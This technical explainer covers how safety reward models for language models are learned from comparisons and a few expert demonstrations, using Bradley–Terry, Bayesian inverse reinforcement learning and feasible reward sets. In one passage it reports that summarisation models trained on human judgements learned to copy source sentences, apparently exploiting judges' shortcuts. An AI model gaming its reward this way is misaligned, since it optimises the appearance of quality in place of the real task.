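# Learning safety reward models for language models from a few expert demonstrations

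## What is a safety reward model, and why learn it from a few demonstrations?

A safety reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns one number for how safe the response is. Developers use it in place of a human judge. They collect a limited number of human judgements, fit the reward model to them, and use its scores to select the language model's outputs or to train the language model. The same technique works for helpfulness or style if people judge the responses by those standards instead of safety.

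Researchers call the wider method reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most early work on it used simulated environments, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language models that continued stories and summarised articles. Training needed a stand-in for the human judge because it ran through 2 million responses, while people made only 5,000 to 60,000 judgements, depending on the task.

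In this report, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response. The policy, $\pi$, is the language model, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe generation as a chain of decisions in which each token is an action and the text so far is the state. Each new state is simply the old text with a token added. The chain has no built-in reward, such as winning a game, so developers have to supply one from data.

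Most work on reward models uses a simpler description, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sets out. The whole response to a prompt is a single action that receives a single score, and then the episode ends. This one-step decision problem, or "bandit" problem, makes learning from experts considerably easier. A person who demonstrates a task to a robot takes a path through a changing environment, so inferring what the person wanted also requires working out where each movement would have led. An expert who answers a prompt makes just one choice from the set of possible responses. In long conversations, a developer can put everything said so far into $x$, but the one-step view still ignores how a reply changes what the user writes next.

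### Training the reward model on comparisons

To train a reward model, developers sample two responses to the same prompt, show both to a person and record which one the person judges better. They could ask for a score out of ten instead, but Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

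The Bradley–Terry model connects these choices to scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace the formula to a model of human choice in which a person perceives the reward of each response plus a random error, and picks whichever sum is larger. If the errors are independent and follow a particular skewed bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula follows. Close calls come out almost at random, and clear ones nearly always go the same way.

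Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to a reply that urges a distressed user to call a crisis line, and 0.5 to a reply that changes the subject. The scores differ by 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first reply 82% of the time. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response a person chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. If the person chooses the crisis-line reply, the loss is about 0.20 and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If they choose the other reply, the loss is about 1.70 and training pushes the scores towards each other about 4.5 times as strongly.

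The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82 per cent, so comparisons alone cannot determine where zero falls on the scale, and developers set it by convention. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, rescaled their rewards to a mean of zero and a variance of one. This is a limitation for safety, because such a reward model ranks responses without establishing that the better one is acceptable.

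In the default design Lambert describes, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token and outputs the score. Developers commonly train on the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting. The judgements are noisy. When members of the Ziegler team chose among four responses, they agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

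### Using the scores

The simplest use leaves the policy alone. The developer draws several responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, a method that practitioners call best-of-N sampling. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

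The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second penalizes drift from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Zeng and colleagues give the ideal solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the starting model was equally likely to produce either of the two replies above, the better one becomes about 4.5 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, about 20 times as likely with $\beta = 0.5$, and less than twice as likely with $\beta = 3$.

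Ziegler and colleagues included the penalty partly to keep the text coherent and partly to keep the policy's responses similar to those people had judged, since the scores are only reliable for such responses. The penalty does not correct errors in the judgements themselves. Their summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the team suspected that some judges had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Any careful reader with enough time can check a summary, but far fewer people can tell whether a reply to a suicidal person is good.

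### Demonstrations and comparisons

A qualified person can also contribute a demonstration, which is a response that an expert wrote or approved as the right answer to a prompt. For example, a clinician might write a reply to someone who has stopped sleeping and sees no point in going on. The reply acknowledges the distress, asks directly about thoughts of suicide, gives a crisis number and doesn't discuss methods. A developer can learn all of this from one reply, including things they might never have thought to ask about.

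A demonstration shows the reply a clinician wrote, but not the alternatives the clinician rejected. If the reply includes a crisis number, every reply of this kind may need one, or this message may have been unusually alarming. The warm tone may be essential, or it may be the clinician's habit. Zeng and colleagues point out that the standard way of inferring a reward from observed choices assumes that all the options are known. A language model's options are every text it could write, so the method has to supply the alternatives itself, and many different reward functions will usually fit the same demonstration.

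A comparison carries much less information than a demonstration. It has two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit, and less if one answer was more likely beforehand. (The four-way choices in the Ziegler study raised the maximum to two bits.) But the developer can choose what to compare. For example, the developer can delete the crisis number from the clinician's reply and ask the clinician which version is better. Apart from the noise in any human judgement, the answer shows whether the number improves the reply to that prompt, which the demonstration left open.

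Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to use demonstrations, trains the policy to make the expert's own words more probable. Reward learning instead infers a standard from those words that can also score responses no expert wrote. Zeng and colleagues report it as a common observation that fine-tuning on demonstrations alone gives worse models than adding a reward model and reinforcement learning, partly because these additions let the policy find good responses outside the demonstrations.

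### Why expert answers are scarce

Zeng and colleagues say that demonstrations typically cost more than comparisons, though they give no figures. Safety demonstrations are also hard to obtain because few people are qualified to write the right answer.

Self-harm is a well-documented case. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 physicians and psychologists from its network of nearly 300 supported this work over several months. Some wrote ideal responses to mental-health prompts, while others rated model responses or gave general advice. OpenAI does not say how many ideal responses they wrote, what these cost, or whether it trained a reward model on them. It reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to compare a new model with older ones. That is about 3 per cent of the number of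 judgements that the Ziegler team used for summaries.

Suitable prompts are also rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01 per cent contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five of the first kind and one of the second. The experts agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71 to 77 per cent of cases, so a single clinician's demonstration is good but not conclusive evidence of the right answer.

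Academic teams may have to rely on one specialist for a lot of work. For *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025), one suicide prevention practitioner trained and supervised two annotators, who labelled accounts of suicide deaths. That task is arguably easier to delegate than writing to a person at risk.

In biosecurity, few people have all the skills needed to test a model. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that most of OpenAI's expert red teamers (people who attack a model to expose its weaknesses) lack expertise in biological risk and may be unable to judge whether an output is harmful. Most biologists have little experience of attacking models, so OpenAI pairs the two groups for its most sophisticated tests. The right answer is also hard to write when a request has both legitimate and dangerous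 uses. OpenAI wants the response to help an expert understand the subject but withhold the detail a novice could misuse, and only someone who knows the field can tell which detail that is. The company did employ trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology, but to create and check evaluation data.

Child safety adds a legal barrier. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) explains that criminal liability in the UK prevented developers from testing whether their systems could produce images of child sexual abuse. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government announced that ministers would be able to authorise particular developers and charities to run such tests. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that the bill containing this amendment is now an act. These sources concern images,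 so they apply to written answers only by analogy. Still, few people can judge which of a model's worst outputs is worse if the law stops most people from producing them.

A developer who is short of expert demonstrations might generate them with a stronger language model. Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations sometimes come from a model such as GPT-4. This provides plenty of answers, but someone qualified must still check that they are right.

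Comparisons also require scarce experts, because a layperson who cannot write a sound answer about virology cannot reliably rank two answers either. But an expert can usually choose between two answers faster than write one. The reason to combine demonstrations with comparisons is therefore to make the best use of a fixed number of expert hours.

### The procedure in four steps

1. Collect demonstrations: experts write or approve the right answer to each of a small set of prompts.
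2. Narrow the candidate reward functions: begin with a wide range of them and lower the weight of those under which the experts' answers would have been poor choices.
3. Query people where the candidates disagree: look for output pairs that the remaining candidates rank differently, and ask a qualified person which response is better.
4. Fit the reward model to the demonstrations and the comparisons together.

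A developer can go round the last two steps several times, since each batch of answers changes which candidates remain and where they disagree.

Demonstrations usually play a smaller role than they do in the four-step procedure. Lambert describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that follows instructions, by fine-tuning the policy on roughly 10,000 demonstrations and training the reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts. The demonstrations influenced the reward model only indirectly, because its training started from the fine-tuned policy. In the four-step procedure, they also shape the reward model directly and help determine which comparisons are worth an expert's time. The procedure combines parts from robotics, language model training and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour that presumably scores well on it. Researchers have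 mostly tested these parts separately.

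## How does a demonstration rule out reward functions?

An expert's answer is evidence about a reward function only under some assumption about how the expert chose that answer. The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that the expert was trying to get a high reward and mostly came close to doing so. To calculate how probable each reward function is given the answer, a developer needs a family of reward functions, a prior probability for each one, and a formula for how likely the expert's answer is under each one. The developer then combines these using Bayes' rule.

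### From features to a posterior

Most of the theory uses rewards that are weighted sums. A feature map, $\phi(x,y)$, turns a response into a short list of numbers, such as whether it refuses or whether it contains dangerous detail, and the reward is

$$r_w(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y) = w_1\phi_1(x,y) + w_2\phi_2(x,y) + \dots$$

The developer fixes the features in advance, so learning the reward means learning the weights, $w$. Abbeel and Ng used this form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how a good driver trades off several aims. When there are few weights to learn, a few demonstrations can narrow them down considerably. But the reward can depend only on what the features record. If no feature records whether a reply gives a crisis number, the learned reward cannot take crisis numbers into account,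 however much data there is.

The starting probabilities are called the prior. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), suggest spreading probability evenly over a bounded range when nothing else is known, or using a distribution that peaks at zero when most situations probably have little reward. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which infers reward functions for language models, gives each weight a bell-curve prior centred on zero, so that no feature matters more than any other before the data are considered.

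The likelihood is the probability of the expert's answer if a given set of weights were the true one. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which better answers are exponentially more likely:

$$P(y \mid x, w) = \frac{e^{\alpha\, r_w(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\alpha\, r_w(x,y')}}.$$

The sum in the denominator, called the normaliser, runs over everything the expert could have written, including the answer they did write. The number $\alpha$ measures confidence in the expert. At $\alpha = 0$ the expert picks at random, and when $\alpha$ is large the expert nearly always picks the best answer. Ramachandran and Amir apply this formula to an agent moving through an environment, so their exponent contains the total reward the agent could still collect after an action. In the one-step setting nothing follows a response, so the exponent contains only that response's reward.

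Only the product of $\alpha$ and $w$ affects the probabilities, so an expert with strong preferences and unreliable judgement looks the same as one with weak preferences and reliable judgement. The robotics paper *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), which combines demonstrations with comparisons, therefore caps the length of the weight vector $w$ at one and uses the confidence number $\alpha$ to set the scale.

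Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for a set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(w) \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The product is valid only if the demonstrations are independent given the weights. If the expert copied the structure of one answer into the next ten, those ten answers provide less evidence than the formula implies.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Three features record whether a reply contains hazardous detail, refuses, and offers support, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are four candidate reward functions, equally likely at the start, and $\alpha$ is 1. An expert writes three replies that each refuse and offer support, $(0,1,1)$. The developer compares each one with a reply sampled from the language model that only gives the hazardous detail, $(1,0,0)$.

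When the sum has only two answers, the Boltzmann formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. *The Alignment Auditor* uses this likelihood to compare an expert output with a baseline output.

| Candidate | Weights | Score of expert answer | Score of model sample | Probability per demonstration | Posterior after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid hazard | (−2, 0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.333 |
| Refuse | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.333 |
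| Support | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.333 |
| Give detail | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.0008 |

The probability of "Give detail" falls from 0.25 to 0.043 after one demonstration, 0.006 after two and 0.0008 after three. The other three candidates remain equally likely. Uncertainty falls from 2 bits to about 1.59 bits after the three demonstrations. More demonstrations of this kind could never take it below 1.585 bits, the uncertainty of a three-way tie.

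The expert's answers fit both "refuse" and "support" because they always did the two together. But "refuse" would also reward a curt refusal to any question, and "support" would reward a warm reply even if it explained how to do the dangerous thing. Ramachandran and Amir open with a similar case, in which an agent keeps taking an action that may lead to any of three states. The agent could be seeking any of the three, so they conclude that only a probability distribution can represent what an observer knows.

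### What the expert left out

The expert's answers contain no hazardous detail, yet they almost eliminated the candidate that rewards it. This effect comes entirely from the alternative in the denominator.

Suppose a developer leaves out the normaliser and scores each candidate by $e^{r}$ for the demonstration alone. The expert's answer contains no hazardous detail, so "avoid hazard" has nothing to penalise and "give detail" has nothing to reward. Both give the answer a reward of 0 and so score $e^0 = 1$. "Refuse" and "support" score $e^2 \approx 7.4$ on each demonstration, and after three demonstrations they share 99.8 per cent of the probability. Although "avoid hazard" fits the expert's behaviour, its probability is only 0.0012, the same as that of "give detail".

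Calculus shows the same thing for any set of weights. The slope of the log-likelihood, which is the direction in which a demonstration pushes the weights, is

$$\nabla_w \log P(y \mid x, w) = \alpha\Big(\phi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim P(\cdot|x,w)}\big[\phi(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

The first term is the feature vector of the expert's answer. The second comes from the normaliser and is the average feature vector of the possible answers, with each answer weighted by its probability under the current reward weights. When the reward weights are all zero, the average for the two answers in the example is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, so the push is $(-0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The weight on hazardous detail goes down because the expert's answer has less of it than the average. Without the second term, the push would be $(0,1,1)$ and that weight would not move.

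This matters more for safety than it might elsewhere, because much of what makes an answer good is what the expert chose to leave out. When a clinician omits methods of self-harm, or a virologist omits the step a novice would need, the omission leaves no text for a feature to count.

The published demonstration prior in Bıyık and colleagues omits this term. They begin with the correct statement that, for fixed weights, a demonstration's probability is proportional to $e^{\alpha w \cdot \phi}$. Their formula for the belief about the weights, which they repeat in the algorithm itself, is then in effect

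$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(w)\, \exp\Big(\alpha\, w \cdot \sum_i \phi(x_i, y_i)\Big).$$

The proportionality sign in the first statement omits a sum over every possible demonstration. That sum is constant for a fixed $w$ but varies with $w$, so dropping it changes which weights look plausible. If the prior is symmetric around zero and a feature is absent from every demonstration, the formula leaves the belief about its weight symmetric around zero too, so it treats the feature as equally likely to be good or bad. Bıyık and colleagues treat the result as an imprecise starting point, which the comparisons they collect afterwards can correct because those comparisons include explicit alternatives. A developer with demonstrations and few comparisons can't rely on that correction.

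This mistake is easy to make, and an older paper by Ramachandran and Amir also makes it. They include the normaliser in the probability of a single action, but their formula for the posterior folds it into one overall constant, and their proof that sampling from the posterior is fast ignores it. Treating the normaliser as a constant means that adding the same amount to every reward raises a candidate reward function's score, even though it would not change the expert's behaviour.

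A developer can avoid most of the damage with little extra computation by measuring features relative to the average of the alternatives. In the example, subtracting $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ from the expert's answer gives $(-0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, and the formula without a normaliser then returns exactly the posterior in the table. The match is exact because the example is symmetrical. In general, this method is an approximation that works best when $\alpha$ is small, and it still requires some alternatives to average over.

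In practice a few alternatives have to stand in for every text a language model could write. They are at least easy to produce. Sun and van der Schaar point out that an observer of recorded behaviour often can't find out what would have happened after a different action, whereas the consequence of choosing a different token is always known. A developer can sample as many replies to the expert's prompt as the budget allows. But the choice of alternatives affects the conclusion, as the same three demonstrations show when the developer sets them against different replies:

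| Set against | Avoid hazard | Refuse | Support | Give detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail (1,0,0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0008 |
| Bare refusal (0,1,0) | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.646 | 0.118 |
| Both of these | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.702 | 0.002 |
| All eight combinations of features | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0008 |
| Nothing (no normaliser) | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.001 |

If a bare refusal is the only alternative, the demonstrations provide no evidence about hazardous detail, because neither reply contains any. With both alternatives, "support" has a clear lead at 0.702, but only because the comparison omits other replies the expert could have given, such as support without a refusal. Once the developer includes that reply and the other combinations, "support" returns to the three-way tie. A small sample of alternatives can therefore produce more confidence than the expert's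 answers justify.

### Posterior, feasible set or single estimate

The posterior is one of three common ways to represent which reward functions remain plausible after the demonstrations. Its advantage is that it gives each candidate a degree of plausibility. A poor candidate's probability falls gradually, so one careless answer from the expert does limited harm. The spread of the posterior also shows how much is still unknown. *The Alignment Auditor* interprets a wide posterior as a sign that many reward functions fit the behaviour.

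But the developer must choose a prior and a formula for the expert's mistakes. If $\alpha$ were 2 in the example instead of 1, the probability of "give detail" after three demonstrations would be about 0.000002, so how strong the evidence looks depends heavily on $\alpha$, which the developer may have guessed.

The posterior also takes a lot of computation to estimate. Ramachandran and Amir use a random walk through possible reward functions, and their method has to keep track of the best policy for each one it visits. They tested it on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, with two imperfect simulated agents as the experts. The average of the sampled rewards was much closer to the true reward than the reward found by Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. This is good evidence for averaging when experts make mistakes, although none of the experts were human. *X-KD* (2026), which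 applies the method to training one language model on another's outputs, calls the posterior intractable and replaces it with a simpler distribution fitted to be close to it. *The Alignment Auditor* uses the same kind of approximation.

A feasible reward set dispenses with probabilities and keeps every reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell characterised this set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as a list of linear inequalities, so that the surviving rewards form a solid with flat sides. For one-step answers the inequalities are short. The expert's answer must score at least as well as every alternative:

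$$w \cdot \big(\phi(x, y_E) - \phi(x, y)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every alternative } y.$$

In the example, this becomes $-w_1 + w_2 + w_3 \ge 0$. The "give detail" reward violates this inequality, so a single demonstration rules it out. The other three rewards satisfy it, and repeating the demonstration changes nothing. Half of all possible weight vectors satisfy the inequality. If the expert's answer must score at least as high as all eight combinations of features, the conditions tighten to $w_1 \le 0$, $w_2 \ge 0$ and $w_3 \ge 0$, which an eighth of the vectors satisfy. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defends working with the whole set of compatible rewards on the grounds that it postpones the choice of one. Earlier methods used a selection rule to pick one immediately.

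A reward function is either in the feasible set or outside it, regardless of how close it comes to fitting the demonstration. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) imagine an expert who eats a muffin when cake and soup are also on offer. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, and another gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. Both fall outside the feasible set because the cake scores higher, although the first is nearly right and the second is badly wrong. Similarly, if the expert makes a single mistake, the inequalities can permanently exclude the true reward.

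Lazzati and colleagues also prove that learning the exact set of feasible rewards can require an enormous amount of data. Their proof uses a one-step problem, so it applies directly to language models. The problem has $S$ situations with two actions in each, and a single feature equals 1 for action A and 0 for action B, so the reward has one weight. If the expert chooses A everywhere, every weight from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert chooses B in just one situation, B must be at least as good as A there, and because the same weight applies everywhere, it must be zero. An algorithm without an observation from that situation can't distinguish the two cases, so it needs at least $S$ observations. For a language model the situations are prompts, so recovering the exact set could require an expert answer to every possible prompt.

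This is a worst case, and it results from requiring exactness. Lazzati and colleagues propose grading each reward by how far the expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible under it. The two muffin rewards then have shortfalls of 0.01 and 1. With this softer standard, they obtain efficient algorithms for problems with very many states, if the rewards and the environment are linear in known features. A feasible set contains infinitely many rewards, so no program can list them all. Their algorithm instead takes one reward at a time and returns a yes or no.

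Another way to relax the feasible set is to allow the expert a stated amount of error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding data from imperfect experts to data from a perfect one can shrink the feasible set significantly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do without the perfect expert in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Each demonstrator has an upper limit on how far their behaviour falls short of optimal. Each limit defines a set of possible rewards, and the method keeps only the rewards in every set. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the result, and is guaranteed to shrink it if the new demonstrator shows enough behaviour that the others did not and has a low enough limit.

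The last option is to keep only one reward function. A maximum-margin method picks the weights under which the expert outscores the best alternative by the widest margin. Ng and Russell did roughly this, with a preference for small rewards. Ramachandran and Amir show that their answer is the peak of the posterior under a prior concentrated near zero, at least when the expert is perfect and the whole policy is known. Maximum-entropy methods instead use the Boltzmann formula and pick the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe the original version, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, as fitting a linear reward to recorded trajectories by maximum likelihood. With few demonstrations, the fit needs some constraint on the weights. In the example, the probability of the expert's answers keeps rising as the weights grow,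 so there is no best value.

For weights of length one, the maximum-margin answer in the example is about $(-0.58, 0.58, 0.58)$. It sensibly penalises hazardous detail and rewards refusal and support, but it rewards these last two equally, so a bare refusal and a supportive reply without a refusal get the same score. A developer who saw only these scores might think the expert was indifferent between the two replies, when the expert has never had to choose between them. The surviving candidates disagree about which is better. "Refuse" gives the bare refusal an 88 per cent chance of winning a comparison, and "support" gives it 12 per cent. A well-chosen query would make use of this disagreement, which a single estimate doesn't show.

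How much a developer loses by keeping one estimate depends on what they do next. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is best for the posterior's average reward has the lowest expected loss. In the example that average is about $(-0.66, 0.67, 0.67)$, almost the same direction as the maximum-margin answer. A developer who had to pick outputs today and cared only about average performance would therefore lose very little by keeping one estimate. But in safety work people often care about more than the average. A supportive reply that includes hazardous detail has an average score of almost zero, about the same as an empty reply, even though one of the three surviving candidates gives it the lowest possible score.

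Kim and colleagues compared the feasible-set and maximum-entropy approaches in a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew about one shortcut and ignored the others. They measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 for the feasible-set method but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum entropy. Maximum entropy gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do most often, and each shortcut was wrongly ignored by 19 of the 20.

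Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to calculator tools. Each of five artificial demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls in place of the others. The feasible-set method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for maximum entropy and 50 per cent for a constant reward. These are strong results for specialists with complementary blind spots, such as those on some expert panels. But the method requires a figure for how far from optimal each demonstrator might be, and nobody has that figure for a clinician. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning it when it is unknown. They also had to add a rule for selecting one reward from the set, which picks the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a much worse baseline policy.

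### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

They needed such a rule because a constant reward, which gives every response the same score, always belongs to the feasible set. Every policy is optimal under it, including the expert's, and every inequality reduces to $0 \ge 0$, which is true. Amin and Singh show that a constant reward remains consistent with the evidence even if an observer sees an agent's complete policy in many different environments.

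The Boltzmann likelihood treats a constant reward a little differently, because it assumes that an indifferent expert would choose at random. If a constant reward is added to the four candidates in the example, and all five start out equally likely, it assigns each demonstration a probability of 0.5, and its posterior probability after three demonstrations is 0.057. More demonstrations would lower that probability, but never to zero. No method strictly excludes the constant reward, but its posterior probability can become negligible, whereas a feasible set needs an extra rule to avoid selecting it.

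A related ambiguity is harmless for most purposes. Under the drift penalty from the previous section, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ in the role of the likelihood. If every starting probability is equal and $\alpha = 1/\beta$, it is also the Boltzmann model of the expert. Now add to the reward an amount $c(x)$ that may differ between prompts but is the same for every response to one prompt. Each term in the numerator and in the sum gains the same factor:

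$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)\, e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}} = \frac{e^{c(x)/\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{c(x)/\beta}\, Z(x)} = \pi^*(y|x).$$

The factor cancels and the policy doesn't change. Solving the first equation for the reward gives the same conclusion from the other direction:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

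Someone who knew the expert's exact policy, $\beta$ and the starting model could work out the first term. The second depends only on the prompt and cannot be inferred from any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied the general version of this problem, in which actions also affect later states. They found that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. When they added an entropy term, which plays the same role as the drift penalty, they could describe exactly which rewards lead to a given policy.

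The missing constant doesn't affect ranking two responses to one prompt, best-of-N sampling or training with the drift penalty. It does affect any rule that compares scores across prompts, such as blocking every response that scores below zero. Adding 5 to all the scores for one prompt could let through responses that this rule was meant to stop. In a linear reward, demonstrations can't determine the weight of a feature that describes only the prompt, such as its topic, because the feature shifts the scores of all responses to that prompt equally.

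The constant added to the reward can vary by prompt only because a one-step policy doesn't choose its prompts. Amin and Singh study agents that move between states. For these agents, only a constant that is the same in every state is guaranteed not to change the optimal behavior, because an agent could otherwise seek out the states with a larger bonus. A chatbot in a long conversation falls between these two cases, since its replies influence what the user writes next.

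Amin and Singh add that multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change how a perfect optimiser behaves either. With a drift penalty, however, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the policy moves further from the starting model.

They call the constant and the change of units representational, because these affect only how the reward is written down. The harmful ambiguity, which they call experimental, is between reward functions that agree on everything observed so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. "Avoid hazard", "refuse" and "support" are ambiguous in this way. A policy trained on "refuse" would refuse harmless questions, and one trained on "support" might not refuse anything.

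This happens because there are few demonstrations, but adding more of the same kind would not fix it. Suppose the expert next gives a plain answer, $(0,0,0)$, to a harmless question about storing medicines, and the developer compares it with a refusal, $(0,1,0)$. The expert's choice has a probability of 0.119 under "refuse" and 0.5 under each of the other three candidates. This single demonstration lowers the probability of "refuse" from 0.333 to 0.106, which a thousand more demonstrations of the original kind could not do.

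Amin and Singh apply the same principle by letting the observer choose the environments in which to watch the agent. They prove that an observer who can design any environment needs only a small number of them, growing logarithmically, to remove the experimental ambiguity completely. When the observer has to choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment at each step does nearly as well as the best possible plan. A language model developer can't redesign the world the expert works in, but can choose which prompts the expert answers and which replies to compare with those answers.

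## How is a reward model built from demonstrations of language model outputs?

The easiest replies to compare with an expert's answers are the language model's own, which cost almost nothing to generate and show where its behaviour differs from the expert's. A developer can train a classifier to tell the two apart and use its score as the reward, or learn a reward and a policy together. A simpler option is to skip training a reward model and compare the probabilities the language model gives a response before and after fine-tuning. Under ideal conditions, these methods estimate the same quantity. With all of them, the reward can reflect differences between expert and model answers that are unrelated to safety, and there are many such differences.

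### Using a classifier's score as the reward

The developer mixes the expert's answers with responses sampled from the policy and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Its output, $D(x,y)$, is the estimated probability that the expert wrote $y$. If $\pi_E(y|x)$ is the probability that the expert answers $x$ with $y$, and each source supplies the same number of texts, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log(1 - D(x,y))\big].$$

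An ideal classifier can set its output for each response separately. A single response contributes $\pi_E \log D + \pi \log(1-D)$ to the total, and the slope of this expression is zero when $\pi_E/D = \pi/(1-D)$. Rearranging gives

$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi_E(y|x) + \pi(y|x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*} = \log\frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}.$$

The classifier's log-odds therefore equal the log of the ratio between the expert's probability of writing the response and the policy's. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses these log-odds as the reward. If the expert would write a response with probability 0.03 and the policy with probability 0.01, the ideal classifier gives a 75 per cent chance that the expert wrote it, and the reward is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. A response that both are equally likely to write gets a reward of zero. Training the classifier requires only samples,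 so the method works even though nobody can compute $\pi_E$ for a human expert.

This fits the account of experts in the previous section. Suppose the expert behaves like the optimal policy under a reward $r$ with a drift penalty, and the developer samples the other texts from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Then the log-odds are $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$, which is the reward scaled by $1/\beta$, plus a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the ranking of responses to that prompt. If a linear classifier's weights start at zero, the first training step moves them in the same direction as in the earlier worked example.

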